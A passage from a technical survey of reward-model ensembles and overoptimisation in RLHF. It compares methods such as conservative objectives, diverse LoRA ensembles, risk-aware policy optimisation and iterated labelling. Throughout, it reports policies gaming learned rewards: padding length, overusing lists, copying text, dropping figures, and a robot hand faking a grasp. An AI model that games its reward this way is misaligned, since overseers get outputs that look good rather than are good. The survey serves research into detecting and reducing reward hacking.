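and the gold score would rise more slowly but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data, such as very long answers that a proxy goes on rewarding for their length. An ensemble's mean reduces independent noise, but avoiding unfamiliar responses requires a signal that the scores there are unreliable.

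In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They propose a law that also includes the amount of preference data and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variance in their results.

### Three ways to combine the members' scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the gold-model design to test three objectives for an ensemble of $K$ members:

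$$r_{\text{mean}}=\bar r,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_k r_k,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K(r_k-\bar r)^2.$$

The last two objectives are conservative because they lower the reward where members disagree. Suppose five members score response A at 1.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.4, and response B at 0.9, 0.7, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1.

| Measure | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
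| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Variance, dividing by 5 | 0.116 | 0.020 | |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.942 | 0.890 | A |
| Mean minus 2 × variance | 0.768 | 0.860 | B |

Four of the five members score A above B, but taking the minimum selects B because of the fifth member's scores. The variance penalty switches to B when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.04. That threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the gap between the means but quadruples the variances, so the threshold would halve to about 0.52. A penalty on the standard deviation doesn't have this problem because it grows in proportion to the scores.

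Both conservative objectives also depend on the members' offsets. Adding 1 to both of the fifth member's scores changes none of its preferences, but the minimum is then 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, so the worst-case objective ranks A higher. The variances become 0.036 for A and 0.260 for B, so the variance-penalised objective ranks A higher for every $\lambda$. Coste and colleagues describe ordinary cross-entropy training without a step to align the offsets, so their objectives may have partly penalised differences in offset.

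### Five members with different seeds

Coste and colleagues used open Pythia language models for the policy and the proxies. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. In one version of the dataset, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

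Coste and colleagues trained the five members of each ensemble on identical data with different seeds. They did not use the bootstrap because training on less data gave worse reward models.

#### Best-of-n selection

They selected from up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the single-member average by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it (70% in the abstract). The two conservative objectives showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

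These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. If a gold score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the improvement is 75%, but adding 1 to every score would make the same rise 21%. Coste and colleagues also report how often the gold model preferred an ensemble's response to a single member's, a measure that doesn't depend on the zero point. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the ensemble won 57.8% of the time with the mean, 58.3% with the minimum and 58.2% with the variance penalty. The next table gives the win rates for the other proxy sizes, also with noisy labels.

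| Proxy size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n selection, most of the improvement came from averaging, and penalising disagreement added at most a few points. The penalty added 7 to 8 points in reinforcement learning with PPO, although win rates there varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single member the ensemble was compared with.

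#### Reinforcement learning

The conservative objectives alone reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the policy's final gold score. With the small penalty, the ensemble results stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

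They also tracked the variance among members during training with noisy labels. It rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimised the mean, but only to about 1.2 times with the variance penalty. The penalised policy had therefore learned to avoid responses on which the members disagreed, although the members could still all have overrated the responses it produced.

Results were noticeably better with ensembles of four than with ensembles of three, and usually similar for four and five. Validation loss poorly predicted which single reward models were safe to optimise. In one set of five, optimising against the model with the highest loss did not cause overoptimisation, while optimising against others with lower losses did.

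The study is the most direct evidence that seed variation alone can help, but its models were small and it used one set of instructions. Zhang and colleagues later tested 7-billion-parameter models and found no clear advantage for a conservative score over the mean. Their ensembles had only three members, the size at which Coste and colleagues also got weaker results.

### Training adapters to differ

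Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, also penalise disagreement, but first try to make the ensemble more diverse. They found that LoRA adapters with different random starting weights did not measure uncertainty well enough, and suspected that the adapters were too similar.

Each adapter includes a matrix $A_k$ that projects the network's activations into a few dimensions. Zhai and colleagues stack these matrices into one matrix $A$ and encourage a high value of

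$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F},$$

where the nuclear norm $\|A\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values and the Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two members each have a single row and both rows are $(1,0)$, the singular values are $\sqrt2$ and 0 and the ratio is 1. If the rows are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is 1.41. A higher ratio therefore means that the adapters read different features of the activations.

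This kind of spread between members may partly reflect the diversity term and the random starting weights rather than a lack of evidence. Zhai and colleagues apply the preference loss to the average of the members' scores, not to each member separately, so members can disagree even on pairs where the labels are clear. If two members score the preferred response 2 points higher, the loss on that pair is 0.13. The loss is the same if one member scores it 7 points higher and the other scores it 3 points lower. Training each member on its own loss would penalise the second member heavily.

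For reinforcement learning, they subtract the standard deviation $u$ from the reward alongside the KL penalty:

$$r(x,y)-\beta_1\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\beta_2\,u(x,y).$$

They argue that the KL term protects only weakly against poor responses that the policy rarely produces. If the policy gives a response half the probability that the starting model did, the log probability ratio is −0.69, and with $\beta_1=0.1$ the KL term adds 0.07 to the reward. An overrated response can therefore receive a bonus from both the learned reward and the KL term the first few times the policy produces it. The uncertainty penalty can reduce the reward immediately if the ensemble members disagree about the response. In practice, they also replace the KL term with a squared version that is never negative.

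Zhai and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on an assistant's replies. For summaries, a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabelled the data for reward models with 350 million parameters, as in Gao and colleagues' design. For the assistant, the reward models had 7 billion parameters and learned from human labels, while the gold model had only 3 billion. Zhai and colleagues chose this smaller gold model because it had trained on more data. In this second test, a rise in learned reward alongside a fall in gold reward might have come from an error in either model.

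They report that the diverse ensembles measured uncertainty effectively and that the penalty was key to reducing overoptimisation. They tested the uncertainty estimates using calibration error, which doesn't show whether the spread identifies individual errors.

### The risk of ending below the starting policy

Another approach changes how far the policy may move on each response. In the October 2026 version of their paper on risk-aware alignment, Banerjee and colleagues define the risk of a policy update as the probability that the new policy achieves no more true reward than the reference policy $\pi_0$. The probability is over the reward models that training could have produced.

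They assume that the vector of learned rewards $R$, with one entry for each prompt and response, is Gaussian and centred on the true rewards $r^*$:

$$R\sim\mathcal N(r^*,\Sigma).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each reward and the covariances between them. The new policy maximises the expected learned reward within a trust region, a limit on how far it may move from $\pi_0$:

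$$\tfrac12(\pi-\pi_0)^\top H(\pi-\pi_0)\le\varepsilon.$$

The matrix $H$ determines how heavily each change in the policy is penalised. The identity matrix penalises a given change in probability equally for every response. For small changes, the usual KL penalty corresponds to a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\pi_0$. Banerjee and colleagues prove that $H=\Sigma$ gives the lowest risk, provided the trust region is too small for any response's probability to reach zero.

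When the reward errors are independent, the optimal update for each response is proportional to

$$\frac{R(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its reward and $c_x$ is the average reward for the prompt, weighted by $1/\sigma^2$. The policy therefore makes large changes only where the reward is precise.

For example, suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and their estimates have standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. An update that ignores the variances mainly moves probability from the first response to the third, but a high estimate for the first often reverses the direction, so the risk is 26%. The covariance-weighted update mostly moves probability from the second response to the third and barely changes the first, which reduces the risk to 7%.

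Banerjee and colleagues give a more extreme example with three options, the worst of which has a very uncertain reward. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, the policy that ignored the variances was worse than the uniform starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the policy that used them. The 0.15% can't be a simple count, because it would equal 1.5 of the 1,000 sets, but the reduction is clearly large.

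Risk in this sense measures only whether the policy improved, not by how much. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) trained 80 GPT-2 policies with an earlier version of the method and 80 with ordinary PPO, using a ten-member ensemble. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score the policies. The risk was 5% with the earlier version and 29% with ordinary PPO, but the average rewards, 0.34 and 0.31, were not significantly different. The variance of the policies' rewards was 0.012 with the earlier version and 0.076 with ordinary PPO.

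### Results with language models

For language models, Banerjee and colleagues combined the weighted score above with the ordinary KL penalty in PPO and called the method Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO). They used 20 reward heads on one Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each run used one head for the reward and the other 19 to estimate the variance. They evaluated the resulting policies with AlpacaFarm's human-preference reward model, which Coste and colleagues also used as their gold model.

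The table shows how often this judge scored the trained policy no higher than the reference policy. The limit is the largest KL divergence from the reference policy at which a run was evaluated.

| Policy and method | Limit 0.5 | Limit 2 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance penalty | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
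| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance penalty | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

At the largest limit, nearly two thirds of the Qwen policies trained with ordinary PPO were no better than the model they started from. The individual heads were weak, agreeing with only 58.6% of held-out human preferences on average. RAPO policies nearly always improved on their starting point, though the table doesn't show by how much. Random variation alone would put an unchanged policy below the reference about half the time, so a risk of 5% implies that most of the improvements were real.

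The precision of these figures is unclear. For Qwen, the paper's text gives 18 to 20 samples at each limit, while a table gives 60 to 69. Several reported percentages, including 4.7%, are impossible with either sample size.

The comparison with the variance penalty is also weak evidence against conservative objectives. Banerjee and colleagues used $\lambda=0.1$, which they describe as the best setting found by Coste and colleagues. But Coste and colleagues found 0.5 best for best-of-n, and also used 0.5 for their PPO win rates. The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores, so the penalty may have been too small to matter here. That would explain why the results with the penalty are almost identical to those of ordinary PPO.

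When the ensemble had five members instead of 20, RAPO's risk on Qwen rose to between 14% and 22%. The risk of ordinary PPO also rose, from 28% to 48% at the smallest limit. Ordinary PPO doesn't use the variance estimate, so something besides the quality of that estimate must have changed, perhaps the reward heads themselves.

### Whether the spread supplies the covariance

The theorem assumes that $\Sigma$ is known. In simulated choices among fixed options, Banerjee and colleagues replaced it with estimates from a few members. Ignoring the variances gave a risk of 3.4%, and using the exact variances gave 0.8%. Estimates from 20 members gave 1.0%, from five members 2.3%, and from three members 5.2%, which is worse than ignoring the variances. Dividing by a noisy variance can give a response far too much weight when the members happen to agree.

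Adding members does not reduce errors that all of them share. The spread does not measure these errors, and the theorem assumes they do not exist. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose every reward model overrates the second response by 1.5 points, so that its average estimate is 2.5. The spread on that response is still 0.5. The covariance-weighted update therefore gives this estimate a large weight, and its risk rises from 7% to 66%. The unweighted update depends little on the second response, so its risk stays at 26%. Giving more weight to rewards on which the members agree is harmful when they share an error.

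Offsets cause a different problem, because the experiments use only the variance of each response's score, which includes the offset. In the full covariance matrix, an offset appears as a covariance between responses and does not affect the optimal update. If offsets add 20 to each variance in the example, the variances rise from 9, 0.25 and 0.25 to 29, 20.25 and 20.25. The weights become almost equal, and the risk is 24%, nearly the same as without weighting. This could happen in practice, since offsets accounted for most of the variance among the ten heads described earlier. Subtracting each head's average score for the prompt before computing the variance would reduce the problem.

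The 20 heads also share one backbone and one set of comparisons, so their spread leaves out the effect of changing either.

The theorem would not apply to language models even with the exact covariance. The trust region has to be so small that no response's probability can reach zero, and a response of a few hundred tokens may already have a probability of $e^{-300}$. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the required limit is too small for a computer to represent. They also pair the weighted score with a KL penalty, although that score is not optimal for that penalty. In an exact test with 16 candidate responses per prompt, this mismatch did little harm when the reference policy was uniform. When the likeliest candidate was 20 times as probable as the least likely, RAPO's risk was 27.3%, compared with 23.4% for the optimal update and 31.8% for ordinary PPO's pairing.

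RAPO's results with language models are therefore experimental evidence for a method based on the theorem but not guaranteed by it. Repeating the training with the variance estimates shuffled among responses would test whether the reduction in risk depends on knowing which rewards are uncertain. If shuffled variances worked as well, the benefit would have to come from some other effect of rescaling the rewards.

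### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model precisely measures one source of error, the gap between a reward model and the labels that trained it. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on those judgements would also have given the trick a high score, so a simulated experiment would have counted it as a success.

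Artificial label noise leaves out the same kind of error. When Coste and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the labels, the better response in every pair still had a 75% chance of being labelled as better, so enough comparisons would reveal the correct order. But if most annotators favour longer answers even when they are worse, as in the earlier example, more comparisons only make the reward model more certain of the wrong order.

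The judge can also share errors with the reward models it evaluates. Banerjee and colleagues trained their heads on AlpacaFarm's human preferences and used a judge trained on preferences collected in the same project. Any bias those annotators shared could raise both scores. Even before any optimisation, the gold model that Zhai and colleagues used for summaries disagreed with 25% of human test labels.

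Optimisation may also lead a policy to responses that the gold model scores inaccurately. Coste and colleagues give example answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model placed the airport 10 miles from the city centre, then repeated several times that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided most of the repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. If the gold model doesn't penalise the factual error, it could score the second answer higher, and the experiment would count this as an improvement.

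## Policy optimisation on human preferences and the errors members share

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences instead of preferences from a gold model. They built pretrain ensembles and finetune ensembles of five members each from the T5 reward models described earlier.

The policies were T5-large for summaries and PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, for assistant replies. Four objectives combined the members' scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation. Reward training on both preference tasks included the centring penalty, so arbitrary offsets should have had little effect on the results.

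### Pretrain ensembles against finetune ensembles

For each ensemble, one response was selected by mean score from 64 on TL;DR (Reddit summaries) and from 32 on helpfulness. The table shows how often the main evaluator, a T5-XXL reward model, scored the selected response above one from the starting policy. T5-XXL is larger than the ensemble members and was trained on the same human comparisons.

| Task and size | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
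|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR at the XL size, the response chosen by a single reward model lost to the starting policy's response on 14.7% of prompts. A finetune ensemble avoided about one in seven of those losses, and a pretrain ensemble avoided about one in three. Across the three sizes, finetune ensembles gave roughly 40% of the pretrain ensembles' improvement on TL;DR and 50% to 70% on helpfulness, without any extra pretraining.

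A pretrain ensemble of five large models did about as well as a single XL model on TL;DR (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on helpfulness (79.2% against 77.9%). The ensemble has 3.9 billion parameters in total and the XL model has 3 billion, so pretraining a bigger model could bring a similar benefit while using similar compute for scoring.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each value of the KL coefficient $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score on TL;DR when the ensembles used the mean.

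| Size and reward | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.03$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Base, finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Base, pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Large, single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Large, finetune ensemble | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Large, pretrain ensemble | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| XL, single model | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
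| XL, finetune ensemble | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| XL, pretrain ensemble | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With base-sized reward models, the single model, the finetune ensemble and the pretrain ensemble all led to overoptimisation at the weakest penalty. With large reward models, the score fell slightly for the single model and the finetune ensemble but kept rising for the pretrain ensemble. Pretraining diversity therefore delayed overoptimisation but did not remove it.

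At the XL size, the two kinds of ensemble score nearly the same in this table. With the median and the weakest penalty, the pretrain ensemble scored 2.43 and the other kind 2.21. Policies trained with the same $\beta$ can also end at different KL divergences, and the paper reports that pretrain ensembles consistently gave more reward for a given divergence. The scores have no error bars, so small differences mean little.

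Most of the benefit of these ensembles came from averaging, and subtracting the spread did not consistently help. In best-of-n selection on helpfulness, the plain mean had the highest win rate for both kinds of ensemble at all three sizes. On TL;DR, the conservative objectives did slightly better at the smaller sizes. Results in reinforcement learning were mixed. With XL models on TL;DR at the weakest penalty, subtracting one standard deviation lowered the finetune ensemble's score from 2.36 to 2.17 and raised the pretrain ensemble's from 2.37 to 2.40.

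On the third task, which rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article, ensembles did little better than single models, and pretraining diversity made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### What a second judge showed

T5-XXL learned from the same preferences as the members, so it may share their mistakes and give high scores to the same failures.

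The second judge, PaLM-2-Large, had not been trained on the preference data. It was given a prompt with two responses and picked the better one. To cancel any bias toward the response shown first, Eisenstein and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight answers for each order and took the majority. This took a lot of computation, so they did it only for policies optimised with XL reward models.

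PaLM-2 evaluations confirmed that ensembles beat single models in best-of-n selection on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but the difference on helpfulness was not significant. After reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles reached equal or better win rates at lower KL divergences.

However, PaLM-2 also showed more overoptimisation than T5-XXL had, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point. T5-XXL's rising scores for XL models in the table above therefore probably overstate how well those policies did. PaLM-2 has its own biases. Earlier research found that ratings from judges of this type correlate well with human ratings, but neither judge is a substitute for human ratings of the final policies.

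### Failures that survived ensembling

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which policies trained on large reward models had drifted far from both the starting policy and the preference data. The mean of a pretrain ensemble prevented none of them.

- Lists. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were in list format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's replies were. Policies trained on three of the individual members reached a similar rate.
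- Length. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and much shorter than those the policy wrote.
- Copying. The longest stretch of text that a summary shared with the original post also doubled. The data contained only a slight preference for copying.
- Brevity under factuality training. News summaries became shorter when the policy earned reward for factual consistency.
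- Missing detail. Those news summaries also contained fewer numbers. A summary that leaves out the figures has fewer chances to contradict the article, but it tells the reader less.

Inspecting the labels beforehand would not have revealed the reward models' preference for lists, since preferred and rejected replies used lists equally often. The models may have learned this preference from features that often accompany lists, or it may have come from pretraining.

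The policy whose summaries doubled in length was trained on the large pretrain ensemble at $\beta=0.01$. The T5-XXL judge gave that setting 2.04, the highest score for any large reward model in the table above, so a developer who relied on this judge would have picked that policy despite the length problem.

A list or a longer summary is sometimes better, so none of these changes is always an error. The evidence of a problem is the size of the shift and PaLM-2's falling win rates. Human ratings of matched responses with and without each feature would show how much of the change was harmful.

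### Why the members extrapolate alike

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research that found deep ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two predictions but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy optimisation moves responses away from that boundary, into regions where all the ensemble members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

An example shows how the spread can stay small. Let $d$ be how much longer a policy's summaries are than those in the training data. Suppose five members have learned to give 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per unit of extra length, while true quality is $d-d^2/4$. True quality therefore rises until $d=2$ and then falls.

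| Extra length $d$ | Mean score | Spread | True quality | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 0.95 | −3.00 | 9.5 |

The spread grows with distance, but the error grows much faster. Near the data the error is smaller than the spread, and at $d=6$ it is more than nine times the spread. A held-out test at $d=0.5$ would not have revealed any problem with the spread.

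Conservative objectives don't help here. The mean and standard deviation are both proportional to $d$, so subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation can't make the policy stop at $d=2$. The mean minus one standard deviation is $0.84d$ and the minimum is $0.8d$, so both keep rising as $d$ grows. Subtracting more than 6.3 standard deviations would reverse the slope, but then the policy would never make its summaries longer and would lose the real improvement up to $d=2$.

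More labels of the same kind would make the failure harder to see. The five members would estimate the slope near the data more precisely and so agree even more closely at $d=6$, although the labels would still contain no evidence about summaries of that length. Real networks need not extrapolate in straight lines, but there is little to make members with the same architecture and training data curve in different directions. Even the members of a pretrain ensemble share an architecture, a text corpus and a set of annotators.

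Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout and other methods that ignore how far an input is from the training data. They recommend methods that represent this distance explicitly. One candidate is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty about an input typically grows with the input's distance from the nearest training examples.

### What disagreement can and can't reveal

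Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the difference between shared and individual errors into formulas. Suppose each member's error on a response is $c+u_k$, where $c$ is common to all $K$ members and the individual parts $u_k$ are independent with equal variance. The variance of the mean score's error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K},$$

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance across members with divisor $K$, is

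$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The second formula does not include the common error. For example, two ensembles might each have five members, every one with a total error variance of 1. In ensemble A, 0.9 of that variance is common to all members, so the disagreement is 0.08 and the mean has an error variance of 0.92. In ensemble B, none of it is common, so the disagreement is 0.80 and the mean has an error variance of 0.20. The disagreement in ensemble B is ten times as large, but its mean is much more accurate.

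The design effect, introduced earlier for comparisons by the same labeller, also applies to ensemble members. If their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the mean of $K$ members is as accurate as the mean of $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent members. With $\rho=0.9$, five members are equivalent to 1.09 independent ones, and adding more members cannot raise that number above 1.11.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far best-of-n selection overstates the quality of the chosen response. If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and the ensemble mean's error has variance $v$, the expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, ignoring offsets that apply equally to every response. For the best of 64 responses, the bound is 2.88 with a single member, 2.77 with ensemble A and 1.29 with ensemble B. The bound extends to searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the errors still have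 mean zero given whatever the search has already found. This condition fails when a policy keeps lengthening its summaries because length earns reward.

They also prove that the members' scores aren't enough to identify the error they share. Adding any function $h(x,y)$ of the prompt and response to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. The score variance common to all 25 T5 members therefore contains both real quality and shared error, which can't be separated using the scores alone.

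An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary, but its noise inflates the estimate of the error members share. If a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, comparing the members with that judge adds the same noise to every member's measured error. A real common variance of 0.2 is then measured as 0.5 when $\tau^2$ is 0.3. Afrin and Shihab address this by measuring the errors against two judges and taking the covariance between the two sets, in which independent judge noise cancels. T5-XXL and PaLM-2 would be a poor pair of judges, because T5-XXL probably shares errors with the members. An exact checker and a language model would be better, where such a checker exists.

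### Why the simulated results were more favourable

Coste and colleagues found that conservative objectives eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection and, with a small KL penalty, in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues write that their own results are more negative. The two studies, both from 2023, differ in several ways.

| Design | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
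| Source of labels | A gold model, with or without 25% random errors | People |
| Responses compared | Written by the starting policy | Written by other models |
| Judge | The gold model that supplied the labels | A model trained on the same labels, and a prompted model |
| Best-of-n | Up to 12,500 responses | Up to 64 responses |
| PPO | Usually 3,000 steps, measured along the way | 20,000 steps, with a new run for each penalty |
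| Members differ in | Reward-training seed | Reward-training seed or pretraining seed |

The source of the labels is a likely cause, because the simulated labels contained only random errors, whereas human annotators can share a bias that every member learns.

The source of the training responses may matter as much. The starting policy wrote the responses that the gold model labelled, so the reward models had already been trained on examples like those the policy produced at the start of optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on responses from other models, such as a 52-billion-parameter assistant for the helpfulness task, so some of the policy's responses could have been unlike the training data from the beginning.

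A gold model used as the judge exposes every departure from its own labels, including errors that all the members share. The T5-XXL judge can miss shared errors, which should have made Eisenstein and colleagues' results look better than they were. Their more negative conclusions came partly from PaLM-2 and from inspecting the responses. Similar checks on Coste and colleagues' policies might also have found problems such as the misplaced Seattle airport.

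Length of optimisation could explain some of the difference in PPO. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because Coste and colleagues made four passes over each set of 256 responses. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its current KL divergence, so it may not yet have exploited the errors it could reach. This explanation fails for best-of-n selection, because Coste and colleagues searched through almost 200 times as many responses as Eisenstein and colleagues and still saw no overoptimisation with the conservative objectives.

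Pretraining diversity can't explain the gap, because it would produce one in the opposite direction. Coste and colleagues' ensemble members all shared a pretrained model, while the failures listed above persisted in ensembles with more varied members.

Tuning may also have helped. For their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalty that gave each method its best final gold score. With noisy labels, the chosen penalty was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the conservative objectives. A developer working with human preferences has no gold score to tune against. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

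### Repeated rounds of reward training

New labels on the policy's own responses can correct errors that the ensemble members share. If a policy has started to write too many lists, people can compare its lists with other responses, and the next reward model can learn from those comparisons. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training and left open whether ensembles would still help if developers regularly retrained the reward model.

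Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a version of this question. Each round worked as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold model labels the better response.
3. A new reward model trains on the labels.
4. A policy trains for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty.

The experiments ran for four rounds, mostly with eight seeds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models were built from language models with 70 or 160 million parameters. The gold model was the same 7-billion-parameter model that Coste and colleagues used, so these results also rest on simulated labels.

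The ensembles consisted of the reward models from successive rounds. With the smaller reward models, optimising the ensemble's mean score was not significantly better than using only the latest model, and neither was averaging the models' weights. Training one reward model on the labels from every round worked best. Earlier models had learned from the responses of earlier policies, so they probably scored the newest responses less reliably, but averaging counts them as much as the latest model.

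Ensembles improved considerably with the larger reward models. By the fourth round, both the mean and the minimum approached the performance of a single model trained on all the labels. The larger models had only 160 million parameters, so this trend may not continue at the sizes developers use.

Repeated labelling reduced overoptimisation more than the choice of objective did. After one round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, while after four rounds they stayed positive for every method of combining the data. Improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, because policies that had overoptimised in one round often failed to recover in the next.

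This answers only part of the open question, because Wolf and colleagues did not use the kind of ensemble that had worked in the one-round experiments, where several seeds are trained on the same data within a round.

### Later tests with human labels

In 2024, Lou and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer 2, a dataset of human ratings, and discarded or penalised responses whose scores were too uncertain. They report better responses from best-of-n selection, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO. In describing the experiments, they mention a three-member ensemble for best-of-n but only single models for PPO and DPO. A single model can also estimate uncertainty, because it predicts a variance for its ratings, so the gains from PPO and DPO aren't clear evidence for ensembles.

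The RAPO experiments of October 2026, described earlier, are more relevant because they used an ensemble trained on human preferences. However, their judge may share the ensemble members' errors, as T5-XXL may.

Pan and colleagues report no reinforcement-learning results for UARM, but they propose a way to use its uncertainty estimates in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and trains the policy on each response's advantage, $(r_i-\mu)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is the response's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

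Their illustration has four responses with a mean reward of 9. A padded response wrongly receives 20 and a good one receives 8, so their advantages are +1.66 and −0.15, and training would discourage the good response. UARM converts the uncertainty of each reward into a noise variance $\nu_i$, subtracts the average noise variance from $\sigma^2$ to estimate the variance $\sigma_s^2$ of the real differences, and uses the advantage

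$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\nu_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s}.$$

If the noise variance is 60 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others, the padded response's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.66. The good response's advantage becomes −0.18, slightly lower than before, because the formula still uses the unweighted mean, which the false score of 20 raises. Weighting the mean by reliability as well would address this.

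An ensemble's variance could serve as the noise variance $\nu_i$ in the same formula. This would reduce the influence of rewards on which the members disagree. But if all the members had given the padded response a reward of 20, its noise variance would be low and its advantage would stay high.

### Use in deployed systems

The InstructGPT paper of 2022 describes a single reward model, and the experiments above don't establish whether any company now trains its products with an ensemble. Researchers who propose other methods object to the computation and complexity that ensembles require. Pan and colleagues call the computational overhead prohibitive for large language models in online training, and *PIRA* (2025), which proposes a different kind of reward model, describes ensembles and related defences as "often complex and difficult to apply in practice". Both groups have an interest in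 stressing these drawbacks. The objection applies mainly to ensembles of full copies, since small heads on one backbone add almost no computation to scoring.

Repeated labelling is more common. Wolf and colleagues describe it as widely adopted in industry, and it needs only one reward model at a time.

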